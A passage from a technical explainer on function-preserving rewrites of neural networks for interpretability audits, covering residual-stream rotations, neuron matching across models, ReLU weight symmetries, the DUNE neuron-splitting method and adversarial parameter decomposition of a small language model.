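The worked example shows how a rotation can change the network's output. For x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the sums that enter h1 and h2 are 1 and 0. Rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, −0.71). ReLU replaces the negative entry with zero, and rotating the result back gives (0.5, 0.5). The output is then 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5, when it should be 1. This happens because ReLU sets negative values along each axis to zero, and a rotation changes which values are negative. Reordering and positive rescaling avoid this problem because they keep each axis and its positive side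 intact.

*QuaRot* rotates the activations after the nonlinear function and undoes the rotation in the outgoing weights. The rotation can't be merged into the weights before the function, so the model has to perform it as an extra step each time it runs. For an auditor, this amounts to looking at combinations of neurons, and the neurons themselves don't change. If the tests of the previous section fail because a layer's neurons are hard to describe, rotating the residual stream won't help, though it may help describe what those neurons read from the stream and write to it.

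### Lining up the axes with concepts

Training may favour some axes of the residual stream over others, although researchers have often assumed that the axes are arbitrary because the function is the same for every choice of Q. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues tested this in 12 language models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters (*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, 2026). They ran pairs of models on the same 627 sentences and matched each axis of one model to the axis of the other whose values correlated most strongly with its own. They then measured the correlation on sentences not used for the matching, and repeated the procedure after rotating the axes at random.

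The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with random ones. The gap is small, but the original axes scored higher in all 12 pairs. They also corresponded better than random axes to brain scans of people reading the same sentences, and to linguistic features such as grammatical correctness and the emotional tone of words. But they fell well short of the best rotation the researchers found. Analysing single coordinates of the stream therefore has some value, but an auditor can expect to do better by choosing the axes.

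*QuaRot* provides another kind of evidence that training affects individual axes differently. In Llama 2 7B, a few coordinates take far larger values than the rest, which makes it hard to store activations in 4 bits. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and their co-authors apply a partly random rotation that spreads these values evenly. The rotation also removes whatever meaning the individual axes had, so a freely chosen rotation can make a model either easier or harder to interpret.

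The choice of Q depends on what the auditor wants to see. *SliceGPT* uses the principal components of the stream, which puts the directions of greatest variation first. These directions are good for compression, but they need not correspond to concepts. With labelled examples of concepts, an auditor can search for the rotation whose axes best predict the labels, as de Varda and colleagues did, and test it on held-out examples. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) reuses existing labels by fitting a map from a new model's internal vectors to a reference space whose dimensions already have descriptions. The map translates the vectors only approximately, so it isn't an exact rewrite of the model.

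Rotation can't fully separate concepts whose directions overlap, because the axes are always at right angles. No two of the five directions in the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found are at right angles, so a rotation can line up an axis with only one of them at a time. A single Q that fits an early layer may also fit a late one badly, because *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites evidence that a concept's direction turns substantially between where it enters the network and where it leaves. Using a different rotation for each layer is still exact if the stream passes through a correcting matrix between layers, but the auditor then has more parts to keep track of. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, insert such matrices in models whose stream they have shortened.

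### Comparing two networks unit by unit

Reordering neurons is useful for comparing two networks, though it doesn't make a single network easier to read. When a developer trains a model further, its neurons usually stay in place, so Shone and Dunlap could compare each neuron before and after the training. Matching neurons by position doesn't work for two models trained separately, or for two copies of a model if someone has shuffled the neurons in one of them.

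Suppose an auditor receives a network with the neurons ReLU(2x1 + 2x2 − 2) and ReLU(x1 + x2) and the outgoing weights −1 and 1. Rescaling each neuron's incoming weights to length 1 gives the first neuron a bias of −0.71 and an outgoing weight of −2.83, and the second a bias of 0 and an outgoing weight of 1.41. These are the standard values of h2 and h1, so the network is the worked example with its neurons rescaled and in reverse order.

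Separately trained networks don't match exactly, so a program has to search for the best pairing of their neurons. Git Re-Basin, which Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for the order of one network's neurons that makes its weights most similar to the other's. Finding the best order for all layers at once is generally computationally intractable. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) explains that the method instead pairs up the neurons in one layer at a time while holding the other layers fixed, which is a much easier problem.

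Researchers usually judge the result by averaging the two networks' weights. If corresponding neurons do the same job, the mixture should perform about as well as the original networks. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which any mixture's loss exceeds the corresponding average of the original networks' losses. Git Re-Basin removed the barrier in its original tests but, according to *BUMP* (2026), only for networks with layer normalization that were 16 to 32 times wider than usual.

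Transformers need more than reordering. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, reorder neurons and attention heads and also rotate the residual stream. Their best method starts from a comparison of the weights and then adjusts the alignment to reduce the loss of the mixtures. They tested it on small image models and on a six-layer language model of the GPT-2 type:

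| Method | Image model, CIFAR-10 | Image model, CIFAR-100 | Language model, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Matching weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, stream reordered only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The figures are loss barriers. The last two rows differ only in whether the method may rotate the stream. Allowing rotation turns a partial match into a complete one for the image models, but even the best alignment leaves a noticeable gap for the language model.

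Tran and colleagues also align the coordinates inside each head. In tests that retrained only the first attention layer, this reduced the barrier to between 7 and 12 per cent of its original height. When they retrained whole models, the barrier disappeared only on small datasets. It remained on ImageNet and three larger text collections, whichever order of heads they tried. They can't tell whether no good alignment exists or their method failed to find it. So an auditor can't yet rely on matching separately trained large language models neuron by neuron.

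A narrower comparison looks only at the residual stream. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) studied nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, that differed only in the random seed used for training. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations less accurately than always guessing the average vector. After McCann fitted a single rotation to one batch of activations from the two copies, the share of variation that the autoencoder explained on the second copy came within 0.025 of its share on the first. If this holds for larger models, auditors could carry labelled features from one model to another with little extra work, but the evidence so far comes from this model and an even smaller one.

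McCann also reports that the fitted rotations look uniformly random, which seems to conflict with de Varda and colleagues' finding that the original axes of different models agree more than random axes do. One of McCann's measures is the distance between the fitted rotation and no rotation. It can't resolve the conflict, because shuffling the 512 axes would give almost the same distance. The other measure compares the rotations' overall statistics with those of random rotations and doesn't test whether single axes correspond, so it could easily miss a correlation gap of 0.02.

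### When the function fixes the weights

If reordering, rescaling and similar changes were the only ways to turn a network into another of the same shape that computes the same function, an auditor could treat its neurons as a property of the function. This condition largely holds for tanh networks. Sussmann proved it in 1992 for networks with one hidden layer and no redundant neurons, and Charles Fefferman gave conditions in 1994 under which it also holds for deeper ones.

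ReLU networks are less tidy, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. This identity lets a neuron trade places with its mirror image if something else in the network can supply the missing z. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives an example with three neurons. The following two networks have the same output for all inputs:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2) + ReLU(−x1 − 1) + ReLU(−x2 − 1) − 6

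y = ReLU(−x1 − x2 + 2) + ReLU(x1 + 1) + ReLU(x2 + 1) − 10

Replacing each neuron with its mirror image leaves behind the three sums x1 + x2 − 2, −x1 − 1 and −x2 − 1. These add up to −4 for every input, so adjusting the constant at the end of the network keeps the function the same. An auditor would describe the second neuron as active when x1 is below −1 in the first network, and the corresponding neuron as active when x1 is above −1 in the other. Both descriptions are correct, and there is no basis in the function for preferring either one.

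Such cases depend on an exact coincidence among the weights, and Ramakrishnan proves that arbitrarily small changes to the weights can remove them in networks with one hidden layer. The worked example is not such a case. Its output bends along the lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 + x2 = 1, so a network with two neurons must use one for each bend. Mirroring either neuron, or both, would make the output slope where x1 + x2 is negative, but it should be flat there. Every two-neuron ReLU network with this function is therefore the worked example with its neurons reordered or rescaled.

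With more layers, exceptions are no longer rare. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, estimated the probability that a randomly initialised network has no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling. It approached 1 as the input and layers became wider, and 0 as the network became deeper. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that whenever the input and all hidden layers have a width of at least two, there is a region of weight settings in which the function fixes the weights up to those two changes. The "most" in the title refers to network shapes, and the theorem doesn't say that most weight settings lie in that region. The paper also constructs regions where the weights can vary continuously without changing the function, even though no smaller version of the network could compute it. Removing redundant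 neurons is therefore not enough to make the weights unique. In May 2026, *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) reported that there was still no known general description of equivalent weights for ReLU networks with more than one hidden layer.

Where uniqueness holds, an auditor without access to the weights could in principle reconstruct a small network's neurons from its outputs. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) lists several methods that recover the weights of an unknown ReLU network, up to reordering and rescaling, by querying it and locating the places where its output bends.

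No comparable result covers large language models. Tran and colleagues proved their theorem for a single attention layer, and they know of no complete account of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model. The uniqueness theorems also apply only to networks of a given shape or networks without redundant neurons, so they don't rule out equivalents with extra neurons, such as the three-neuron version of the worked example.

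## Splitting neurons that respond to several concepts

An equivalent network may have more neurons than the original, and an auditor can use the extra ones to separate the concepts that a polysemantic neuron responds to. The simplest exact way to add a neuron is to copy an existing one and divide its outgoing weight between the copies. The three-neuron version of the worked example contains two such copies of h2, one of them rescaled. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, illustrated this step on a network with the same shape as the original example, with two inputs and two ReLU neurons. Their general rule gives each of n copies 1/n of the original outgoing weight, and it works with any nonlinear function because identical neurons always have identical activations. They wanted to save training time by letting developers widen a trained network and continue training it instead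 of starting again. *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) counts Net2Net as one of only two earlier methods of this kind.

Duplication leaves the network as hard to read as before, since both copies respond to whatever h2 responded to. The copies could also stay identical during further training, so Chen and colleagues add a little noise to the copies' weights, which makes the rewrite approximate. Copying can also mislead an auditor. If h2's outgoing weight of −2 were divided into −5 and 3, someone who looked at the copies one at a time would think that one lowers the output and the other raises it.

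### Dividing the incoming weights

Separating concepts requires dividing what goes into a neuron. A neuron's weighted sum is easy to break into smaller sums, or subunits. For h1, two subunits are enough:

u1 = x1

u2 = x2

h1 = ReLU(u1 + u2)

The split is exact for all inputs because the subunits are added before the ReLU. Applying ReLU to each subunit first would change the output, but only when the inputs have opposite signs. For example, at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, h1 is 0, but ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) is 1.

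The same mistake does more damage with h2. Its subunits could be x1 − ½ and x2 − ½, each with half the bias. If ReLU came before the addition, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) would both give 0.5 instead of 0. The network would then output 0 for all four binary inputs.

### How DUNE chooses the division

*DUNE* ("disentangling units with no error"; Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) divides a neuron's weights according to the concepts the neuron responds to. The method assumes that if a neuron responds to both dogs and violins, the two concepts reach it through different neurons in the previous layer.

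DUNE runs a probing set of images, which need no labels, through the model and keeps the places in the images where the neuron's activation is highest. For each place, it multiplies every activation in the previous layer by the weight that connects it to the neuron. The resulting contribution vector shows which earlier neurons were responsible. DUNE scales each vector to length 1 so that only the pattern of contributions matters, not their total strength.

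The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then finds dense groups of similar vectors, leaving out ambiguous ones and determining the number of groups, K, from the data. If there is only one group, DUNE leaves the neuron unchanged. Otherwise, it takes a weighted average of the vectors in each group c, with more weight on clear members, and scales it to length 1 to get r(c).

Each group gets one subunit. For every earlier neuron j, DUNE has to decide which subunits receive its weight Wj. A set S of subunits wins the weight if

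ρ × (smallest |rj(c)| inside S) > (largest |rj(c)| outside S)

where ρ is at most 1, and a smaller ρ demands a clearer lead. The smallest set of top-scoring subunits that meets the condition shares the weight equally:

wj(c) = Wj / |S| for subunits in S, and 0 for the others

If no set wins, all the subunits share it:

wj(c) = Wj / K

Each subunit receives Wj/|S| in the first case, where |S| subunits share the weight, and Wj/K in the second, where K subunits share it, so the parts add up to Wj. DUNE divides the bias in proportion to each subunit's average share of the weights. The subunits therefore add up to the original weighted sum on every input, and any nonlinear function is applied after they are added. DUNE tries 20 values of ρ for each neuron and keeps the one that best separates the groups.

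As an illustration, suppose that a neuron reads from three earlier neurons, which respond to fur, strings and brightness, and that ρ is 0.5.

| | Fur | Strings | Brightness | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Contributions on dog pictures | 4 | 0 | 1 | |
| Contributions on violin pictures | 0 | 4.5 | 1 | |
| Weights of the dog subunit | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Weights of the violin subunit | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

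The dog subunit gets the fur weight and the violin subunit gets the strings weight. Scaled to length 1, the two brightness contributions are 0.24 and 0.22, which are too close to assign the brightness weight to one subunit, so both share it. On a dog picture, the dog subunit's value is 4 and the violin subunit's is 0, which add up to the original neuron's value of 4.

### Results on image models

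The main test used DINOv2-B/14, a transformer that turns images into vectors. Bağcı and colleagues split the 768 outputs that its last feedforward layer adds to the residual stream into about eight times as many subunits. The layer's hidden neurons supply the contributions to these outputs. Rotating the residual stream would change the outputs, so it could also change which concepts the subunits separate, even though the rotation and the split are both exact rewrites.

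The researchers measured how readable the units were in two main ways. The coherence score measures how similar the model's own internal vectors are at the places where a unit responds, using the 100 images that activate the unit most and counting strong activations more. Identical vectors would score 100. The other measure, SIM@1, describes each unit with a single concept. A separate model estimates how strongly that concept is present in new images, and the score is the correlation between these estimates and the unit's activations, multiplied by 100.

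Two further measures show how well the rewrite preserves the function. Accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly with the rewritten layer. R² is the share of variation in the original outputs that the rewrite reproduces.

| Units | Coherence | SIM@1 | Accuracy (%) | R² (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original outputs | 36.2 | 10.49 | 84.3 | 100 |
| DUNE subunits | 64.85 | 34.09 | 84.29 | 100 |
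| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.92 | 31.80 | 82.86 | 90.28 |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.56 | 33.01 | 81.26 | 84.75 |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.59 | 8.13 | 84.27 | 99.97 |
| Transcoder | 35.79 | 17.16 | 79.70 | 82.17 |

The table includes three designs of sparse autoencoder. Two produced readable units but lost some of the model's accuracy. The third, JumpReLU, kept almost all of the accuracy, but its units were less coherent than the original model's. DUNE avoided this trade-off, though its SIM@1 score is only about one point higher than the Archetypal autoencoder's, with a standard deviation of 0.85 across three samples of the probing data. A correlation of 0.34 also means that one concept usually explains only a small part of what a subunit does.

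The coherence score depends on the model's own vectors, so the researchers also used three vision-language models to judge the units. Each model compared the top nine images of two units side by side and chose the more coherent set. DUNE won 67 per cent of its comparisons, against 43 per cent for the original outputs. Only a form of matrix factorisation did better, with 78 per cent, but it reproduced just 57 per cent of the variation in the outputs.

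Results on other image models were less consistent. On ConvNeXt V2, a convolutional network, coherence rose from 9.9 to 32.7, but SIM@1 rose only from 18.2 to 18.5, while the Matching Pursuit autoencoder reached 33.0. On a larger version of DINOv2, all four autoencoders in the comparison scored higher than DUNE on SIM@1. The outputs matched the original model's exactly in every case, but an auditor can't assume that the subunits will be equally readable.

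Bağcı and colleagues also ran each method three times on the same data. DUNE's subunits had an average similarity of 91.7 per cent between runs, compared with 86.9 per cent for the Archetypal autoencoder, the most stable of its kind, and 65.1 per cent for the transcoder. The comparison somewhat favours DUNE because the autoencoders and transcoder started from different random weights each time, whereas DUNE has no random start and varies only through small numerical differences in the clustering. The test also doesn't show whether DUNE would find the same concepts in a different set of images.

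Splitting the layer took 26 to 30 hours on one graphics processor. The rewritten model took 436 milliseconds to process a batch of 256 images, compared with 374 for the original.

### Intervening on subunits

If a subunit carries a concept, changing it should affect that concept and little else. The researchers tested this with LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images, on 2,955 pairs of an image and an object in it. For an image of a cake, for example, they asked the model whether there was a cake and calculated how much each subunit pushed the answer towards "yes" rather than "no". They then suppressed the subunits that pushed it towards "yes" and had the model describe the image again.

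Stronger suppression removes the object more often but also disturbs the rest of the description. The fairest comparison is therefore between settings that removed the object about equally often:

| Units suppressed | Target object gone (%) | Other objects still mentioned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DUNE subunits | 54.1 | 67.0 |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 52.9 | 60.4 |
| Original outputs | 55.4 | 41.3 |

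DUNE's subunits gave more precise control than the alternatives, but switching off an object's subunits still left the object in almost half of the descriptions and removed a third of the other objects. In some examples the model replaced the object with a related one, such as a train with a tractor on a gravel path, or a dog with a bird. The subunits for "train" therefore don't contain everything the model represents about the vehicle, and an auditor who switches them off shouldn't assume that the model no longer uses that information.

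### Results on language models

An appendix to the DUNE paper applies the method to two small language models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B. It again splits the outputs of feedforward layers, this time into about 25 to 28 times as many subunits. The rewritten models' next-token predictions matched those of the originals to the precision reported.

The subunits were only partly easier to interpret. In layer 16 of Gemma, an AI judge wrote a description of each unit and used it to predict which new passages would activate the unit. Its predictions scored 62.1 for the original outputs, 75.9 for the subunits, and 80.7 for both the best autoencoder and the best transcoder. In another test, the judge had to find the one passage in five that didn't activate the unit. DUNE scored 20.8 per cent, hardly better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. DUNE outscored the other methods on a third test,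 which required predicting how strongly a unit responds to each part of a new text, but it scored only 8.3 out of 100.

Bağcı and colleagues attribute the weaker results largely to how the tests define an active unit. DUNE's subunits are rarely exactly zero, so many faint responses count as activity when the threshold is low. With the threshold at 25 per cent of a unit's maximum, DUNE's score on the first test rose to 85.5, the highest of any method. At 75 per cent, its odd-one-out score rose to 38.3, still below the 42.6 scored by one of the autoencoders. This is a reasonable defence, but it also means the descriptions are reliable mainly for strong activations.

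The judge described output 139 of the Gemma layer as "text describing software development and troubleshooting", although the output also responded to ordinary conversation. DUNE divided it into 24 subunits, and the evaluation described eight of them. One responded to discussions of the Middle East, one to font settings in web pages and one to dates in system logs. An auditor could form a separate hypothesis about each of these, which was hardly possible for the original output.

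### Other ways to split a neuron

DUNE builds on two methods for image classifiers. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) also clusters the contributions from the previous layer, but leaves the network unchanged and treats each cluster as a "virtual" neuron. When a new image activates the original neuron, the method calculates the contributions and finds the closest cluster. This separated the lipstick and wild boar responses of one neuron in the classifier ResNet-50. Grouping images by these contributions produced visually more uniform groups than grouping them by the activations of the neuron's whole layer, which also reflect unrelated things in the picture.

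PURE doesn't change the network, so it can't change the network's function. But a virtual neuron has no value of its own that an auditor could set to zero. PURE can therefore sort the cases in which a neuron was active, but it doesn't let an auditor intervene on each group to test whether it has a separate effect. The user also has to choose the number of clusters in advance, so PURE will divide even a neuron with a single meaning.

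Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, do build the split into the network. A channel is a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in an image. One channel in ResNet-50 responded to digital clocks and cauliflowers. Let A be the weights that matter mainly for clocks, B those that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and C the rest. The method creates one channel with A + C and another with B + C. Since this counts C twice, a third, residual channel with only C enters the sum with a weight of −1:

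(A + C) + (B + C) − C = A + B + C

Across all the channels that Hesse and colleagues split in this layer, the two new channels' activations averaged 114 and 125 per cent of the original for their own concepts, and −9 and −21 per cent for the other concept. The residual channel stayed close to zero, so they consider it unnecessary to explain. DUNE avoids the residual channel by dividing C among the subunits. It also removes two other restrictions of Hesse and colleagues' method, which needs images with class labels and separates only two concepts at a time.

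*MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) lets the split change the model's output. Its classifier scores each class, such as a species of bird, by adding up about five features. If a feature responds to both gulls and sparrows, a picture of a gull also raises the scores of some sparrows. The method divides such a feature into concepts based on which neurons inside the network are on when the feature is active. It then assigns each class only to the concepts that fit it, so a picture of a gull no longer raises the sparrows' scores.

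The rule for choosing the active concept is designed to keep the model's top prediction the same, but the scores of the other classes change, so this isn't an exact rewrite. To test whether the split is useful, the researchers calculated how many classes a list of the model's predictions must include to contain the right answer 88 per cent of the time. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the split made these lists 66 per cent as long as before. An exact split couldn't shorten the lists, because it would leave all predictions unchanged.

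Norrenbrock and colleagues also trained classifiers on a mixture of bird and car pictures, so that they knew which classes shouldn't share a concept. MonoQPM completely separated the birds from the cars in all three types of network they tested on this mixture, without being told which was which. Few real audits have such a clear answer to check against, but an auditor could build a similar test to see whether a splitting method works on a given type of model.

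### Exact splits can have wrong labels

Any division of a neuron's weights is exact if the parts add up to the original, so an R² of 100 per cent is no evidence that the subunits correspond to concepts. Bağcı and colleagues tested this by dividing weights at random into the same total number of subunits. The random subunits had a coherence of 35.7 and a SIM@1 of 13.4, close to the original outputs' 36.2 and 10.5 and far below DUNE's 64.9 and 34.1. DUNE's higher scores therefore come from the contribution patterns, not simply from having more units. An auditor can easily run the same comparison.

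Replacing HDBSCAN with k-means, a simpler clustering algorithm that needs the number of groups in advance, lowered coherence to 52.7 but slightly raised SIM@1, to 35.6. The choice of ρ mattered little unless it was 1. In a smaller test with four times as many units as the original, fixing ρ between 0.05 and 0.95 gave a coherence of 62 to 65, while fixing it at 1 gave 50. These scores show that the method is robust on average, but a particular subunit could still have the wrong label.

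The probing set affects the labels more directly, as the worked example shows. If the probing set contains only the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), DUNE divides h1 into x1 and x2. Adding many copies of (1, 1) creates a third group of contributions, halfway between the others. With ρ = 0.5, the subunits become ½x1, ½x2 and ½x1 + ½x2. Someone might label the third subunit "both inputs". Both divisions are exact, but h1 only adds the inputs, and neither division makes that clearer.

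Rare concepts pose a greater problem for audits. In the main DINOv2 test, DUNE used the 400,000 highest activations of each output and required each group to have at least 1,000 members, so a concept that accounted for fewer of these activations could not get its own subunit. Neither could a concept that was missing from the images or activated the unit only weakly. Because DUNE selects the highest values, it also excludes a unit's behavior at its negative pole. An auditor can partly correct for these omissions by adding images or texts relevant to the audit, repeating the procedure with the signs reversed and allowing smaller groups. In the smaller test, lowering the minimum group size to 100 reduced coherence from 62.7 to 58.0 and raised SIM@1 from 28.6 to 35.6.

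Even a well-labelled subunit can be misleading on its own. At x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, the subunits of h1 are 1 and −1, so h1 is 0. An auditor who saw only the first subunit would think that x1 was affecting the output through h1, even though the second subunit cancels its effect. DUNE's subunits often take negative values and are active on most inputs, so the auditor has to look at all the subunits of a neuron together. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the subunits harder to interpret, but point to the steering results as evidence that they are still useful.

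Because DUNE treats each neuron separately, subunits of different neurons may also represent the same concept. Removing the duplicates would make the model easier to survey, but the rewrite would no longer be exact. The method so far covers only linear layers and the simplest kind of convolution. It does not split attention heads, so an auditor using DUNE on a transformer still needs another way to study how information moves between positions.

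## Splitting weights into parts that sum to the original

Parameter decomposition splits weights as DUNE does, but it works on whole weight matrices and in every kind of layer, including attention. It writes each matrix as a sum of simple parts, chosen so that only a few of them matter on any one input. An auditor who wants to know why a model gave a certain answer could then study only those parts. The full sum is an exact rewrite, but using only a few parts for a given input is an approximation that needs testing.

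### Why an exact sum is not enough

In the worked example, both inputs reach both hidden neurons with a weight of 1, so all four entries of the incoming weight matrix are 1. With one row per input and one column per neuron, and a semicolon between rows, two ways of splitting it are:

By input: (1 1; 1 1) = (1 1; 0 0) + (0 0; 1 1)

By neuron: (1 1; 1 1) = (1 0; 1 0) + (0 1; 0 1)

In the first split, one part carries x1 to both neurons and the other carries x2. In the second, one part carries x1 + x2 to h1 and the other carries the same sum to h2. Both splits are exact, and so are infinitely many others. The matrix could also stay whole, because adding the inputs and sending the sum to both neurons is already a simple operation.

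Researchers therefore also require that few parts be necessary on any given input and that each part be simple. The first requirement depends on what "necessary" means. On the input (1, 1), the worked example outputs 0 because h1 and −2 h2 cancel. Halving the incoming weights with the biases unchanged gives h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and an output of 1, so the weights matter on this input. Removing all of them still gives 0, so a test that tried only total removal would miss their effect.

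A stricter definition calls a set of parts sufficient only if the output stays the same however much of the other parts one removes, in any combination. The necessary parts are then the smallest sufficient set:

| Split | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By input | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| By neuron | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Undivided | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

On these four inputs, the undivided matrix does best. If the data never included (1, 1), all three would tie at 2, and we would need a further rule about simplicity to choose between them.

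### From whole-network parts to rank-1 parts

Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in January 2025 with attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each part was a complete set of weights for the whole network, so 100 parts took 100 times the model's memory. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each part mattered, kept the top k, and trained those to reproduce the model's output. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, point out problems besides memory. The user has to choose k in advance, the method recovered the known mechanisms of toy models only within a narrow range of settings, and gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a part.

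Their own method, from June 2025, uses rank-1 parts. Each part belongs to one matrix and consists of a read vector v and a write vector u. For an input x, the part adds (x·v)u to the matrix's output, so it reads one quantity from the input and writes it in one direction. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 weights, but each rank-1 part can be described with 1,536 numbers. A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, which lets the method separate concepts in superposition.

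The stochastic method replaces k with learned estimates. For each part, a small auxiliary network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1, and the part is multiplied by a random number between g and 1. A part with importance 1 therefore stays intact, while a part with importance 0 may shrink by any amount. The training loss penalises high importances and any difference between the shrunken network's output and the original's. The method recovered the known mechanisms in several toy models, including two on which the attribution-based method had failed.

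### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Random removal tests only a sample of the possible combinations, and the damaging ones may be too rare to turn up. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added an optimiser that looks for the worst combination. They write each weight matrix as

W = v1ᵀu1 + v2ᵀu2 + … + vCᵀuC + Δ

where Δ is whatever the C parts leave over. This remainder guarantees that the sum is exact, even if the parts are useless. To stop Δ from doing the real work, the method fixes its importance at 0 on every input, so the model has to function without it. Training uses five loss terms:

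| Loss term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most damaging removals the optimiser finds | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random removals | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | The total importance of all parts on each token | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Parts that matter on many tokens | 0.0001 |
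| Remainder size | The squared entries of Δ | 10,000,000 |

A spurious split of the worked example shows what the adversarial term is for. Suppose someone adds a part that carries x1 to h1 and another that subtracts the same amount. The parts still sum to the original weights, and removing both extra parts changes nothing. On the input (1, 0), random removals change h1 by a third on average. An adversary would remove only the subtracting part, which raises both h1 and the output from 1 to 2.

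A larger fake decomposition could work the same way, with a separate part for each training text that reproduces the model's output on that text, regardless of how the model computes it. Keeping only the "important" part would then give perfect results on every training text. Switching on several of the supposedly unimportant parts as well would ruin the results.

The frequency term deals with a fault that Bushnaq and colleagues noticed in some decompositions: a single rank-1 part doing two unrelated jobs, one when its reading was strongly positive and one when it was strongly negative, much like the two poles of a neuron. Splitting such a part doesn't reduce total importance, so training needs another reason to do it. If a part matters on s tokens, the two minimality terms together charge it in proportion to

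s + ½ s log₂(1 + s)

which costs more for one busy part than for two that share its work. On the four binary inputs of the worked example, the charge is 7.2 for the split by input, 7.5 for the split by neuron and 6.0 for the undivided matrix. Without (1, 1) in the data, the charges are 3.0, 3.6 and 3.6, and the split by input wins. The choice among exact sums thus depends on the data, as it does for DUNE.

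### Results on a language model

The researchers decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on the Pile, a large text dataset. They split all 24 attention and feedforward matrices but not the embeddings. Of the 38,912 parts they provided, 9,972 were in use at the end. On average, 205 of these (about 2 per cent) mattered for any one token, or eight or nine per matrix.

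The number of parts in use seems to depend more on the model than on the settings. Four runs with between half and four times as many available parts all ended with 6,500 to 7,000 in use, by a slightly different count. Transcoders trained on the same model used almost proportionally more units when more were available, often by splitting one broad unit into several narrow ones.

The table gives the model's prediction error under each kind of removal. The last column compares this error with that of the original model earlier in training.

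| What remains of the weights | Loss | Equivalent share of training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4 |
| Parts randomly reduced, down to their importance | 2.84 | 26.9 |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8 |
| Only parts with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3 |
| Every part multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4 |
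| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0 |

The parts and the remainder sum exactly to the original model. Leaving out the remainder barely changes the loss, so the parts hold nearly everything the model uses. Keeping only the important parts raises the loss more, from 2.71 to 2.94, which lowers the typical probability given to the correct next token by about a fifth.

Adversarial removal does far more damage, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts matter a great deal. The researchers measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the same next-token probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, 3.84 after 80, and 25.3 after 160. For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would diverge from the original by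 at most 10.8.

Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but argue that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. Unused parts each add a little noise that normally cancels out, and an unrestricted adversary could remove only the parts whose noise happens to be negative. They therefore make the adversary use the same removals across a batch of text, which tends to expose systematic flaws rather than accidental ones. They have no rule for how much robustness is enough. A sensible minimum for an auditor is to test the removals that the audit's conclusions depend on.

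Transcoders trained on the same objective as this decomposition can reproduce the output more accurately, raising the loss by as little as 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for the decomposition. But the 0.18 figure applies when every replaced layer receives the original model's internal vectors. When errors from earlier replacements could reach later ones, the same kind of transcoder raised the loss by about 3, while the increase for the decomposition hardly changed.

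### Attention across several heads

Splitting the query and key matrices also splits the attention scores. If x is the current token's vector and x′ an earlier one's, a head's score is the sum over all pairs of a query part (vq, uq) and a key part (vk, uk) of

(x·vq) (uq R ukᵀ) (x′·vk)

The outer factors measure how strongly each token matches what its part reads. The middle factor depends only on the distance between the tokens, because R is the rotation from rotary position encoding. The sum is exact except for the remainders, so an auditor can see how much each pair of parts contributes to a score.

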